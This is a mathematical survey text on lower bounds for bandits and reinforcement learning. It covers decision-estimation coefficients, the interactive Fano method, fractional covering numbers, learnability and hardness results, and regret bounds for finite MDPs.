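On this class the risk proof needs only $M_1$. If $M_1$ is close to the reference under $\bar p$, its good arm must be one that the algorithm outputs with probability at most about $1/A$, so the final decision is almost always bad for $M_1$. If we add the bandit with equal means to the class, $M_1$ may be that bandit. Every arm is good for it, so the bound has to come from $M_2$.

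Since $\bar M$ is only a midpoint, it could even lie outside the set of mixtures. This gains only constant factors, and for the offset coefficient there is a short argument. Suppose the minimax theorem applies, as it does with finitely many decisions and bounded rewards. The opponent may then commit to a distribution $\mu$ over models before the learner chooses $p$. Draw $M$ and $M'$ independently from $\mu$, and let $M_\mu$ be the mixture of models with weights $\mu$. For any reference $\bar M$ and any decision,

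$$4\,\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M,\bar M)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M,M')\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M,M_\mu)\big].$$

The left inequality is the triangle inequality, and the right one holds because the squared distance is convex. Replacing $\bar M$ by the mixture $M_\mu$ therefore changes $\gamma$ by at most a factor of 4. Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for the constrained regret coefficient under a regularity condition, but their proof is long, and they ask whether a simpler one exists.

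### Regret with a reference from the class

The conditioning step fails for regret because the same distribution is used for both exploring and earning reward. In the earlier bandit with coins, the learner gets its information from the few rounds in which it plays the extra decision. Conditioning its play on decisions that are good for $M_1$ removes those rounds. A model $M_2$ may then be close to the reference under the conditioned play, even though the full history distinguishes the two. This cannot happen in the risk proof, because conditioning affects only the final decision and leaves the record of exploration, $\bar q$, unchanged.

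Foster and colleagues therefore start with reference models in the class, for which a single alternative is enough. Let $\bar p$ now be the algorithm's average play over all rounds under $\bar M$, and let $\delta$ be the regret coefficient for $\bar M$ at a radius $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt{CT}$, with $\delta\ge8\varepsilon$. If $\bar p$ loses at least $\delta/10$ per round under $\bar M$, the regret on $\bar M$ is at least $\delta T/10$.

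Otherwise, let $M$ be the model within the limit on which $\bar p$ loses most, which is at least $\delta$. The mean rewards of $\bar p$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two models, so the best value under $M$ exceeds the best value under $\bar M$ by at least $0.9\,\delta-\varepsilon$. By the same reasoning as for risk, at least half of the algorithm's play under $\bar M$ goes to decisions that lose $\delta/8$ or more under $M$. At least 40 percent of its play does so when $M$ is true, and the regret on $M$ is at least

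$$0.4\cdot\frac{\delta}{8}\cdot T=\frac{\delta T}{20}.$$

Here $\bar M$ plays the role of $M_1$. The proof uses the algorithm's low regret under $\bar M$, so it does not yet cover a reference model outside the model class.

### Adding the reference to the class

The remaining step is to show that if some algorithm has expected regret at most $R_0$ on every model in the class, then another algorithm does almost as well, up to a factor of order $\log T$, on the class with $\bar M$ added. The lemma that shows this requires that the best value under $\bar M$ exceed the best value under any model in the class by at most a small number $\kappa$.

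The new algorithm runs the old one and keeps a running total of how far its rewards have fallen short of the best value under $\bar M$. When the total reaches

$$R=4R_0+\kappa T+8\sqrt T,$$

it restarts the old algorithm from scratch and resets the total. After $L=\lceil\log_2T\rceil$ such failures, it plays the best decision of $\bar M$ for the rest of the game.

If $\bar M$ is true, each run adds at most $R+1$ to the expected regret, and there is no more regret after the last failure, so the total is at most $(R+1)L$.

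Suppose the true model $M$ is in the class. By Markov's inequality, a run's regret exceeds $4R_0$ with probability at most 1/4. By Doob's maximal inequality, the noise in the rewards adds more than $8\sqrt T$ at some point with probability at most 1/4. The difference between the best values adds at most $\kappa T$. Each run therefore fails with probability at most 1/2, and all $L$ runs fail with probability at most $1/T$. If they all fail, the loss is at most $T$, so this case adds at most 1 to the expected regret, which is at most $L R_0+1$ in total.

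The requirement on best values does not change the coefficient when $\kappa=\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$. Suppose the best value under $M$ is more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ below the best value under $\bar M$. Within the limit, the mean reward of the learner's play differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two models, so the learner loses less under $M$ than under $\bar M$. The opponent would therefore rather pick $\bar M$, and every such $M$ can be dropped. This choice of $\kappa$ makes $\kappa T$ at most of order $\sqrt T$.

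The model $\bar M$ is a legitimate reference for the enlarged class, so the lower bound of $\delta T/20$ applies to the new algorithm. In any class that contains a hard two-armed bandit, $R_0$ is at least of order $\sqrt T$, so the new algorithm's regret is at most of order $R_0\log T$. Therefore $R_0$ is at least of order $\delta T/\log T$, even when the reference lies outside the original class.

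The guarantee under $\bar M$ is weak at moderate horizons. For $T=1{,}000{,}000$, $R_0=10{,}000$ and $\kappa=0.001$, $L=20$ and $R=49{,}000$, so the guarantee is about 980,000, only slightly below the trivial bound of one million. Foster and colleagues note that the same two-part argument would also prove the bound for risk, but with more logarithmic factors than the direct proof.

To prove the newer regret bound without the logarithm, Foster and Rakhlin average the algorithm's play only up to the first round at which the algorithm's regret under the reference $\bar M$ reaches a set amount. This limits the average play's loss under $\bar M$, even if $\bar M$ is a mixture on which the algorithm later does badly.

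## Adding the cost of estimation to the bound

The proofs in the last section compare a reference with at most two models. They measure how hard it is for a learner to notice that the reference is wrong, but not how hard it is to find the true model among many.

Suppose a bandit has $2^{20}$ arms, about a million. One arm always gives reward 1 and the others always give 0. Each arm also has a long list of zeros and ones, which the learner knows, and any two lists differ in at least a quarter of their entries. Besides the arms, the learner can choose an extra decision that gives no reward but reveals one randomly chosen entry of the good arm's list, along with its position.

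The constrained coefficient for risk is zero here at any radius below 0.35, for any number of arms. If the reference is a mixture with a weight of at least 1/2 on one arm, the learner plays that arm to explore and names it at the end. Every model with a different good arm is then at a squared distance of at least 1/2 from the reference. For all other mixtures, the extra decision separates every model from the reference by a squared distance of at least 1/8. The coefficient therefore suggests that a fixed number of rounds is enough, however many arms there are.

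But each round has only two possible outcomes, apart from the position, which is unrelated to the good arm. After $T$ rounds the learner can therefore distinguish at most $2^T$ cases. If the good arm is random, the learner names it with probability at most $2^{T-20}$, so it needs at least 19 rounds to be right half of the time. The required number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of models. Fano's method is the classical way to prove such a bound.

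### Fano's method for a fixed sample

Suppose the true parameter is one of $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$. A statistician sees data $Y$, gives an answer $a$ and loses $L(\theta,a)$. Fano's method assumes that no answer is good for two candidates at once:

$$L(\theta_i,a)+L(\theta_j,a)\ \ge\ 2\Delta\qquad\text{for all }i\neq j\text{ and every answer }a.$$

Draw $\theta$ uniformly from the candidates. The mutual information $I(\theta;Y)$ is the average KL divergence between the distribution of the data under $\theta$ and the mixture of these distributions over all candidates. It measures, in units of natural logarithms (nats), how much the data reveal about $\theta$. Whatever the statistician does, the average loss is at least

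$$\Delta\Big(1-\frac{I(\theta;Y)+\log2}{\log m}\Big).$$

For $m=2^{20}$, $\log m$ is about 13.9, so a statistician whose data carry 6 nats of information still has an average loss of at least $\Delta/2$. With two candidates, the bound is trivial.

The $\log m$ comes from a comparison with the case where $Y$ is independent of $\theta$. In that case, the loss is below $\Delta$ with probability at most $1/m$, because any answer has loss below $\Delta$ for at most one candidate. When $Y$ depends on $\theta$, the mutual information between them limits how much this probability can increase.

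In 2024, Chen and colleagues named three obstacles to using Fano's method when a learner chooses its own data. First, the classical version covers only data whose distribution depends on the parameter alone. Second, the mutual information involves the mixture of all possible histories, which is hard to analyse for an algorithm that adapts over $T$ rounds. Third, the separation condition fails in most decision problems, as in the earlier example with arm 7.

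### Ghost data

Their interactive Fano method keeps the comparison with useless data and drops the separation condition. Fix an algorithm, and let $X$ be the full outcome of a run, meaning the history and the final decision. Write $\mathbb P^M$ for the distribution of $X$ under model $M$, and $L(M,X)$ for the loss. The proof may use any prior $\mu$ over models, any loss level $\Delta$ and any reference distribution $Q$ over outcomes. Chen and colleagues call an outcome drawn from $Q$ "ghost data", because it is independent of the true model. Its success rate is

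$$\rho=\mathbb P_{M\sim\mu,\,X\sim Q}\big(L(M,X)<\Delta\big).$$

Let $D$ be the KL divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, the total variation distance or any other measure of the same family (the $f$-divergences). Write $D(a,b)$ for the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $a$ and $b$. The theorem is that if $\rho\le1-\delta$ and

$$\mathbb E_{M\sim\mu}\big[D(\mathbb P^M,Q)\big]\ <\ D(1-\delta,\rho),$$

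then the algorithm's loss is at least $\Delta$ with probability at least $\delta$, when $M$ is drawn from $\mu$ and the algorithm runs under $M$. The average loss is then at least $\delta\Delta$, and so is the loss on the worst model.

The proof compares two distributions of the pair $(M,X)$. Under $P_0$, the model comes from $\mu$ and the outcome from $\mathbb P^M$. Under $P_1$, the model comes from $\mu$ and the outcome from $Q$. Since $M$ has the same distribution in both cases, the divergence between $P_0$ and $P_1$ is the left side of the condition. Let $s$ be the probability of a loss below $\Delta$ under $P_0$. Under $P_1$ this probability is $\rho$. By the data-processing inequality,

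$$D(s,\rho)\ \le\ \mathbb E_{M\sim\mu}\big[D(\mathbb P^M,Q)\big]\ <\ D(1-\delta,\rho).$$

For $s\ge\rho$, $D(s,\rho)$ increases with $s$, so $s$ must be smaller than $1-\delta$.

### The older methods as special cases

Each of the earlier methods corresponds to a choice of divergence, prior and reference distribution.

| Method | Divergence | Prior | Reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fano | KL | uniform over $m$ candidates | mixture over the candidates |
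| Two-point | total variation | two models, equally likely | mixture of the two |
| Assouad | total variation | for each coordinate, two halves of the hypercube | mixture of the two halves |
| Constrained coefficient | squared Hellinger | one model $M$ | run of the algorithm under $\bar M$ |

With Fano's choices, the average divergence is the mutual information and separation gives $\rho\le1/m$. In the two-point method, separation gives $\rho\le1/2$, and the total variation distance from each model's distribution to the mixture is at most $\frac12 D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mathbb P^{M_1},\mathbb P^{M_2})$. The algorithm therefore loses at least $\Delta$ with probability at least $\frac12(1-D_{\mathrm{TV}})$.

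Assouad's method applies the same argument to each coordinate, replacing the two models with the average over sign vectors with $\theta_i>0$ and the average over those with $\theta_i<0$. For linear bandits on the cube, this gives a regret lower bound of $\frac18d\sqrt T$, half of the earlier $\frac14d\sqrt T$, because the theorem counts only whether the loss reaches $\Delta$.

For the constrained coefficient the prior contains a single model, and the ghost data come from running the algorithm under the reference model $\bar M$. Let $\bar q$ be the algorithm's average play under $\bar M$ and $\hat\pi$ its final decision. Data processing and the addition rule for squared Hellinger distance give

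$$\sqrt{\mathbb P^{M}\big(L(M,\hat\pi)\ge\Delta\big)}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\mathbb P^{\bar M}\big(L(M,\hat\pi)\ge\Delta\big)}-\sqrt{7T\,\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\bar q}\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))\big]}.$$

The inequality applies however $M$ and $\bar M$ differ, as long as the algorithm, when run under $\bar M$, often ends with a decision that would be bad under $M$. If this happens in half of the runs and the term under the last root is 0.01, the final decision is bad in at least 36 percent of runs when $M$ is true.

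### From quantiles to expectations

This inequality leads to a version of the coefficient that depends on how often a loss occurs. Let $L_\delta(M,p)$ be the largest $\Delta$ such that a decision drawn from $p$ loses at least $\Delta$ under $M$ with probability at least $\delta$. The quantile coefficient is

$$\mathrm{pdec}^{q}_{\varepsilon,\delta}(\mathcal M,\bar M)=\inf_{p,\,q}\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\Big\{L_\delta(M,p)\ :\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim q}\big[D_{\mathrm H}^2(M(\pi),\bar M(\pi))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

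As before, the coefficient of the class, $\mathrm{pdec}^{q}_{\varepsilon,\delta}(\mathcal M)$, is the largest value over references $\bar M$ that are mixtures of models in $\mathcal M$. At the radius $\varepsilon=\frac1{10}\sqrt{\delta/T}$, for every algorithm there is a model on which its risk is at least $\mathrm{pdec}^q_{\varepsilon,\delta}(\mathcal M)$ with probability at least $\delta/2$. The proof takes the algorithm's exploration and final decision under $\bar M$ as the learner's $q$ and $p$, and applies the inequality to the model the opponent chooses in reply. The second root is then at most $0.27\sqrt\delta$, so the probability is at least $0.53\,\delta$.

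The quantile theorem holds for any loss, including the error in estimating a parameter, and does not require the learner to see its rewards. In the earlier example with hidden rewards, a random decision was bad with probability 0.0001 under every model. The quantile coefficient at $\delta=1/2$ is zero in that example, consistent with the learner's negligible risk, while the constrained coefficient gave a false bound.

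In general, the quantile coefficient can be much smaller than the constrained one because it ignores large losses that are rare. When the loss is lost reward and the learner sees its rewards, Chen and colleagues show that the two nearly agree:

$$\mathrm{pdec}^{c}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal M)\ \le\ \mathrm{pdec}^{q}_{\sqrt2\varepsilon,\delta}(\mathcal M)+\frac{2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}{1-\delta}.$$

To prove this, take a learner whose final decision in the quantile game loses at most $\Delta_0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ under every nearby model. Let $\tilde M$ be the nearby model with the highest best value, and restrict the learner to final decisions that lose at most $\Delta_0$ under $\tilde M$. These decisions earn almost the same under any other nearby model, and the best value there is no higher, so their average loss there is little more than $\Delta_0$. The restriction removes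 the rare large losses that the quantile game allows.

With $\delta=1/2$ the two results give, for every algorithm, a model on which

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Risk}(T)]\ \ge\ \frac14\Big(\mathrm{pdec}^c_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal M)-4\sqrt2\,\varepsilon\Big),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac1{20\sqrt T}.$$

This improves on the 2023 theorem, because the factor 1/4 is about 27 times the earlier 3/320 and the radius no longer contains a logarithm. A similar argument shows that, on some model, the regret is at least about $\frac T2\,\mathrm{dec}^c_\varepsilon(\mathcal M)$, minus a term of order $\sqrt T$, with probability at least 1 percent.

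### Bounds that depend on the failure probability

Let $r(\delta)$ be the smallest value for which some algorithm keeps its loss at or below $r(\delta)$, except with probability $\delta$, on every model. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* bounds $r(\delta)$ for small $\delta$ with a two-point argument. If the losses under $M_1$ and $M_2$ add up to at least $2\Delta$ for every outcome, and

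$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbb P^{M_1}\,\|\,\mathbb P^{M_2})\ <\ \log\frac1{4\delta(1-\delta)}$$

for every algorithm, then $r(\delta)\ge\Delta$. The condition on the divergence implies $D_{\mathrm{TV}}<1-2\delta$, by the sharper form $D_{\mathrm{TV}}\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}}$ of the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality, so the algorithm fails with probability above $\delta$ on one of the models.

Take two arms with normal rewards of variance 1 and means $g/2$ and $-g/2$, in one order or the other. In every run the regrets under the two models add up to $gT$, and the divergence is $g^2T/2$. Choosing the largest allowed $g$ gives

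$$r(\delta)\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac T2\log\frac1{4\delta(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $T=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.001$ this is about 166, twice the 83 from the earlier argument. The two models in that argument differed at only one arm, by twice the gap. Swapping the means changes each arm's mean by the gap, so the gap can be twice as large for the same divergence.

Expected loss is at least $\delta\,r(\delta)$ for every $\delta$. In the example, $\delta=0.001$ gives a lower bound of 0.17 on expected regret, while the best choice, $\delta\approx0.23$, gives 9.5. The paper also has a Fano version, which needs no separation between models.

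### Information about a direction

For linear bandits the two-model bounds on risk were of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, while the true rate is $d/\sqrt T$. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Complexity and Optimal Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits*, recover the missing factor by tracking how much information a learner can collect over all $T$ rounds. Chen and colleagues derive their method from the interactive Fano theorem. Let $I_\mu(T)$ be the largest mutual information between the model and the history that any algorithm can achieve when the model comes from $\mu$. If every fixed decision satisfies

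$$\mu\big(M:\ L(M,\pi)\le\Delta\big)\ \le\ \tfrac14e^{-2I_\mu(T)},$$

then every algorithm has a model on which its expected loss is at least $\Delta/2$.

Let the decisions be the unit ball in $d$ dimensions, let the noise have variance 1, and draw the entries of $\theta$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\lambda/d$. The length of $\theta$ is then about $\sqrt\lambda$. After $t$ rounds the posterior is again normal, and its inverse covariance matrix is

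$$\Sigma_t=\frac d\lambda I+\sum_{s\le t}\pi^s(\pi^s)^\top.$$

Round $t$ adds $\frac12\log(\det\Sigma_t/\det\Sigma_{t-1})$ nats on average, so the sum over the rounds telescopes. The trace of $\Sigma_T$ is at most $d^2/\lambda+T$, because no decision is longer than 1. For a given trace, the determinant is largest when all eigenvalues are equal, and hence

$$I(\theta;\mathcal H^T)\ \le\ \frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{\lambda T}{d^2}\Big).$$

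To keep the rewards bounded, the proof conditions on $\|\theta\|_2\le r$ with $r=2\sqrt\lambda$, which at most doubles the bound.

For $d=100$, the directions within a squared distance of 1/2 of the direction of $\theta$ cover a fraction of about $7\cdot10^{-17}$ of the sphere. Finding one of them takes about 37 nats, so the condition above holds if the learner can collect at most 18. This is the case over a million rounds when $r=0.088$, and a typical $\theta$ then has length 0.044. With probability at least 1/2, the final decision is more than a squared distance of 1/2 from the right direction and loses at least a quarter of the length of $\theta$. The risk is therefore at least about 0.005 and the regret at least about 5,000, close to the 6,250 that Zhang and colleagues prove in 102 dimensions. In general, when $r$ is a small multiple of $d/\sqrt T$, the learner collects only a small fraction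 of $d$ nats, so the risk is of order $d/\sqrt T$.

Rajaraman and colleagues developed the method for ridge bandits, whose mean reward is $f(\langle\pi,\theta\rangle)$ for a known increasing function $f$ and an unknown $\theta$ of length 1. Let $x=\langle\pi,\theta\rangle$ be how well the learner's decision currently matches $\theta$. A fixed decision matches a random $\theta$ to degree $x$ with probability about $e^{-dx^2/2}$, so reaching $x$ takes about $dx^2/2$ nats. If $f$ is odd, a round at level $x$ gives at most about $f(x)^2/2$ nats. Up to constants and logarithms, reaching $x=1/2$ therefore takes at least

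$$d\int_{1/\sqrt d}^{1/2}\frac{\mathrm d(x^2)}{f(x)^2}$$

rounds. For $f(x)=x^3$ this is of order $d^3$. With $d=100$, a random decision has $x$ of about 0.1 and a mean reward of about 0.001, so the learner needs about a million rounds before it earns much. The minimax regret is of order $\min\{T,\,d^3+d\sqrt T\}$, up to logarithms. With constants set to one, it grows by 1 per round for the first million rounds, stays near a million until $T=10^8$, and then grows like $100\sqrt T$. UCB and algorithms based on regression oracles are provably suboptimal for some problems of this kind.

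### The fractional covering number

The mutual information proof needs a prior tailored to each problem. Chen and colleagues also give a measure of estimation cost for any class. The fractional covering number at accuracy $\Delta$ is

$$N(\mathcal M,\Delta)=\inf_p\ \sup_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \frac1{p\big(\pi:\ L(M,\pi)\le\Delta\big)}.$$

Here the learner has no data and draws one decision from a distribution $p$ of its choice. $N$ is one over the probability that this decision is within $\Delta$ of the best, under the best $p$ and the worst model for that $p$. If any one of $A$ arms may be the only good one, the best $p$ is uniform and $N=A$. On a Lipschitz bandit in $[0,1]^d$, a uniform draw lands within $\Delta$ of the best point in every coordinate with probability at least $\Delta^d$, so $N\le\Delta^{-d}$ even though the class is infinite.

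$N$ is at most the number of models, because the learner can draw a model at random and play its best decision. It can also be much smaller. When the mean reward is a concave function on a $d$-dimensional set, the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate the class grows exponentially in $d$, but $\log N$ is of order $d$ up to logarithmic factors. For estimation problems whose loss is a distance, $N$ lies between the ordinary covering numbers at radius $2\Delta$ and at radius $\Delta$.

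The lower bound assumes that there is a reference model $\bar M$, inside or outside the class, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(M(\pi)\|\bar M(\pi))\le C$ for every model and decision. For normal rewards with variance 1 and means between 0 and 1, the bandit with all means equal to 0 gives $C=1/2$. Run any algorithm under $\bar M$ and look at its final decision. By the definition of $N$, there is a model $M$ for which this decision is within $\Delta$ of the best with probability at most about $1/N$. Suppose the algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1/2 when $M$ is true. The KL divergence between the two histories is at most $CT$, so data processing gives

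$$CT\ \ge\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tfrac12\,\big\|\,\tfrac1N\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\log\frac N4,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad T\ \ge\ \frac{\log N(\mathcal M,\Delta)-\log4}{2C}.$$

With fewer rounds than the bound requires, some model gives the final decision a loss above $\Delta$ with probability at least 1/2. In the example with $2^{20}$ arms and lists, $N=2^{20}$ and one can take $C=\log2$, so the bound is 9 rounds. At least 19 rounds are actually needed, and the constrained coefficient gave only a constant bound.

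The upper bound comes from an algorithm that draws $n=N\log(1/\delta)$ decisions independently from the best $p$ and runs UCB on them as if they were unrelated arms. The probability that all $n$ decisions miss the target is at most $(1-1/N)^n\le\delta$. Otherwise, the regret is at most $T\Delta$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{nT}$, up to logarithms, so about $N/\Delta^2$ rounds are enough for an average regret of order $\Delta$.

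$N/\Delta^2$ is exponentially larger than $\log N$, and no bound that depends on $N$ alone can close this gap. The table shows the gap for $\Delta=1/4$, with constants set to one and logarithmic factors omitted.

| Class | $\log N$ | True order of rounds | $N/\Delta^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated arms | 6.9 | $A/\Delta^2=16{,}000$ | $16{,}000$ |
| Linear bandit on the unit ball, $d=100$ | 44 | $d^2/\Delta^2=160{,}000$ | $2\cdot10^{20}$ |

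The upper bound is tight for unrelated arms, because trying one arm gives no information about the others. A linear bandit has about $e^{44}$ essentially different directions, but every reward gives information about all of them, so the number of rounds needed is polynomial in $\log N$.

Restricting the class to models close to the reference improves the lower bound by making $C$ smaller. In the linear bandit, suppose that $\theta$ has length $4\Delta$. Then $C=8\Delta^2$, while $\log N$ is still 44, so the learner needs at least about $2.7/\Delta^2$ rounds. In $d$ dimensions this gives a bound of order $d/\Delta^2$, the same as the two-model argument. The bound is still too small by a factor of $d$ because $C$ is the information from a decision that already points along $\theta$, while a learner that does not yet know the direction gets about $d$ times less information from each round.

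Any algorithm must satisfy both this bound and the one from the constrained coefficient. For convex model classes, under regularity conditions, the two bounds together determine the sample complexity up to a quadratic factor and logarithmic factors.

### Which noisy bandits are learnable

The exponential gap does not matter for whether a problem can be learned at all. Let $\mathcal H$ be any class of mean reward functions with values between 0 and 1, and let the rewards be normal with variance 1. Call $\mathcal H$ learnable if, for every $\Delta>0$, some algorithm has average regret at most $\Delta$ on every function in $\mathcal H$ after a finite number of rounds, which may depend on $\Delta$. Chen and colleagues prove that

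$$\mathcal H\text{ is learnable}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad N(\mathcal H,\Delta)<\infty\ \text{ for every }\Delta>0.$$

If $N$ is infinite at some accuracy, the lower bound exceeds every finite $T$. If $N$ is finite at every accuracy, running UCB on randomly sampled decisions succeeds. Lipschitz functions on the cube are learnable because $N$ is finite for them. An infinite set of unrelated arms is not learnable, because any distribution over the arms gives some of them arbitrarily small probability, which makes $N$ infinite.

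Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, extend this to an opponent who may pick a new function from the class in every round. The learner still competes with the best fixed decision. The class is learnable exactly when, at every accuracy, $N$ is finite for the convex hull of the class, which is the set of all mixtures of its functions. This condition is the same whether or not the opponent reacts to the learner's choices.

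An example shows why mixtures matter. One of decisions $a$ and $b$ earns 1 and the other earns 0. Among infinitely many other decisions, one earns 0.9 and the rest earn 0. For any single function, $a$ or $b$ is optimal, so $N=2$. If the opponent flips a coin in every round to decide whether $a$ or $b$ earns 1, both average 0.5. The best fixed decision is then the one that earns 0.9, and no learner can be sure of finding it in any fixed number of rounds.

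### Learnability without noise

Without noise, a finite $N$ is still sufficient for learning, since the learner can add noise to its rewards and run the same algorithm. But it is no longer necessary, because one exact reward is a real number that can encode any amount of information. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) gives a class with arms $1,2,3,\dots$ and an extra decision whose reward identifies the best arm. One query is enough without noise, but under normal noise of any positive variance, no finite number of queries suffices for the whole class.

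*Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (Hanneke and Yang, 2023) constructs a class whose noiseless learnability depends on how many real numbers there are compared with other infinite sets. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) leave this question open, so they can neither prove nor refute that the class is learnable. Since a finite $N$ guarantees learnability, this can happen only when $N$ is infinite at some accuracy. The result is compatible with the noisy theorem because the construction relies on exact rewards.

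Brukhim and colleagues show with a much simpler argument that no combinatorial dimension can characterize noiseless learning, even for finite classes. The best-known combinatorial dimension is the VC dimension, which determines whether a class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable. For any such dimension, we can prove that a class has dimension at least $k$ using only a finite set of inputs and the values that functions in the class take there. Suppose we pick an input $x_0$ outside this set and change every function so that its value at $x_0$ names its best decision. The proof still works, so the dimension is still at least $k$, but a learner now needs only two queries, one at $x_0$ and one at the decision named there.

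The amount of noise can also change how fast the learner learns. Another of their examples has $K$ arms and an extra decision whose mean reward encodes the best arm, so $N=K$. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the learner needs on the order of $K^{2/3}\sigma^2$ queries, up to logarithms, when $\sigma^2$ is at least of order $K^{-2/3}$. For $K=1{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$ this is about 100, which is between $\log N\approx7$ and $N$. The learner plays the extra decision about 100 times to narrow the choice to about 100 arms, then tries those one by one. When $\sigma^2$ is slightly below $K^{-2/3}$, the learner can name the best arm with probability 3/4 after a single query.

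All these bounds count rounds and allow unlimited computation between them. Brukhim and colleagues construct a class with $2^{n+1}+1$ decisions in which two noiseless queries always suffice, but no algorithm can find the best decision in time polynomial in $n$ unless RP = NP. If RP = NP, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would have a fast randomised algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

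The reward of the first decision encodes a logical formula with $n$ variables. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, one such assignment is a decision whose reward may reveal the best decision. A learner with unlimited time can find this assignment by brute force and query it, but a fast learner would have to solve the satisfiability problem. Finding a function in the class that fits past data, predicting rewards and maximising a known function are all easy for this class, so the hard part is choosing what to query. With normal noise of variance 1, a learner needs on the order of $n^2$ queries for a similar class, up to logarithms, and still cannot find the best decision in polynomial time unless RP = NP.

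## Finite and linear Markov decision processes

A bandit learner can try any decision immediately, but in an MDP the learner must first reach the state where an action matters, and the reward may come many steps later. The standard lower bounds handle both complications by embedding a bandit in an MDP. In this section $T$ is the number of episodes, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so the total reward in an episode of $H$ steps can be as large as $H$. Earlier sections scaled the total to lie between 0 and 1.

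### A waiting room, a tree and a coin

In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) build an MDP with a waiting state, a good state, a bad state and a tree. The learner starts in the waiting state and chooses one of $m$ times to leave it. It then walks down the tree, where each action leads to a different branch, until it reaches one of $L$ leaves. An action at a leaf leads to the good or the bad state with probability 1/2 each, and the learner stays in that state until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, but only from the latest step at which a learner can arrive, so waiting does not reduce the expected reward.

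The exception is one combination of step, leaf and action, for which the probability of reaching the good state is $1/2+\Delta$. With 10 states and 2 actions, the tree has 7 states, of which 4 are leaves. If $H=30$ and $m=10$, there are $10\cdot4\cdot2=80$ such combinations, and the good state gives reward in the last 17 steps.

Every episode contains exactly one leaf action, so it amounts to one play of a bandit with $n=mLA$ arms. Each play returns a random total reward of either $W$ or 0, where $W$ is the number of steps that can give reward. Let $M_0$ be the model without a better arm and $M_j$ the model in which arm $j$ is better. If $N_j$ is the number of plays of arm $j$ in $T$ episodes, the expected regret under $M_j$ is $W\Delta\,(T-\mathbb E^{M_j}[N_j])$.

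For $\Delta\le1/4$, a play of arm $j$ adds at most $4\Delta^2$ to the KL divergence between the histories under $M_0$ and $M_j$. Pinsker's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb E^{M_j}[N_j]\ \le\ \mathbb E^{M_0}[N_j]+T\Delta\sqrt{2\,\mathbb E^{M_0}[N_j]}.$$

Under $M_0$ the expected play counts add up to $T$, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality their square roots add up to at most $\sqrt{nT}$. Averaging the regret over all $n$ models and setting $\Delta=\sqrt{n/(8T)}$ yields

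$$\frac1n\sum_{j}\mathbb E^{M_j}[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ \ge\ TW\Delta\Big(1-\frac1n-\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2T}n}\Big)=W\sqrt{\frac{nT}8}\,\Big(\frac12-\frac1n\Big).$$

In the example with a million episodes, the better arm wins with probability 0.503, and the regret is at least about 26,000 on some model. A learner that never finds the better arm has regret of about 54,000.

The number of leaves is at least $S/4$. With $m=H/3$, and a tree that takes at most $H/3$ steps to cross, $n$ is at least $HSA/12$ and $W$ is at least $H/3$. Domingues and colleagues conclude that for $T\ge HSA$ every algorithm has an MDP on which

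$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(T)]\ \ge\ \frac1{48\sqrt6}\sqrt{H^3SAT}.$$

Jin and colleagues had sketched this bound in 2018 with a different construction but without a complete proof.

### Where each factor of H comes from

The rate is $H\cdot\sqrt{H\cdot SA\cdot T}$. The first factor of $H$ arises because one lucky transition yields reward for about $H/3$ steps. The $H$ under the root counts the steps at which the better action might be available.

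If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the learner no longer has to find the right moment to leave the waiting state. Domingues and colleagues then drop that state, which leaves about $SA$ arms and a bound of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$. If instead the transitions can vary between steps but the total reward of an episode is at most 1, the reward for finding the right arm falls from order $H$ to order 1, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{HSAT}$. The constrained coefficient gave the same rate for finite MDPs, with $C$ of order $HSA$.

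| Class of MDPs | Up to 1 per step | Up to 1 per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, transitions change with the step | $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ | $\sqrt{HSAT}$ |
| Finite, same transitions at every step | $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$ | $\sqrt{SAT}$ |
| Linear or linear mixture, transitions change with the step | $d\sqrt{H^3T}$ | $d\sqrt{HT}$ |

Many papers use $T$ for the number of steps, which is $H$ times the number of episodes. The first entry then becomes $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, which is easy to confuse with the second row.

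### Stopping with confidence

The same MDPs also show how long a learner must explore before it can output, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\Delta=2\varepsilon/W$, a policy is good enough for $M_j$ only if it plays arm $j$ with probability above 1/2, and no policy can do that for two arms.

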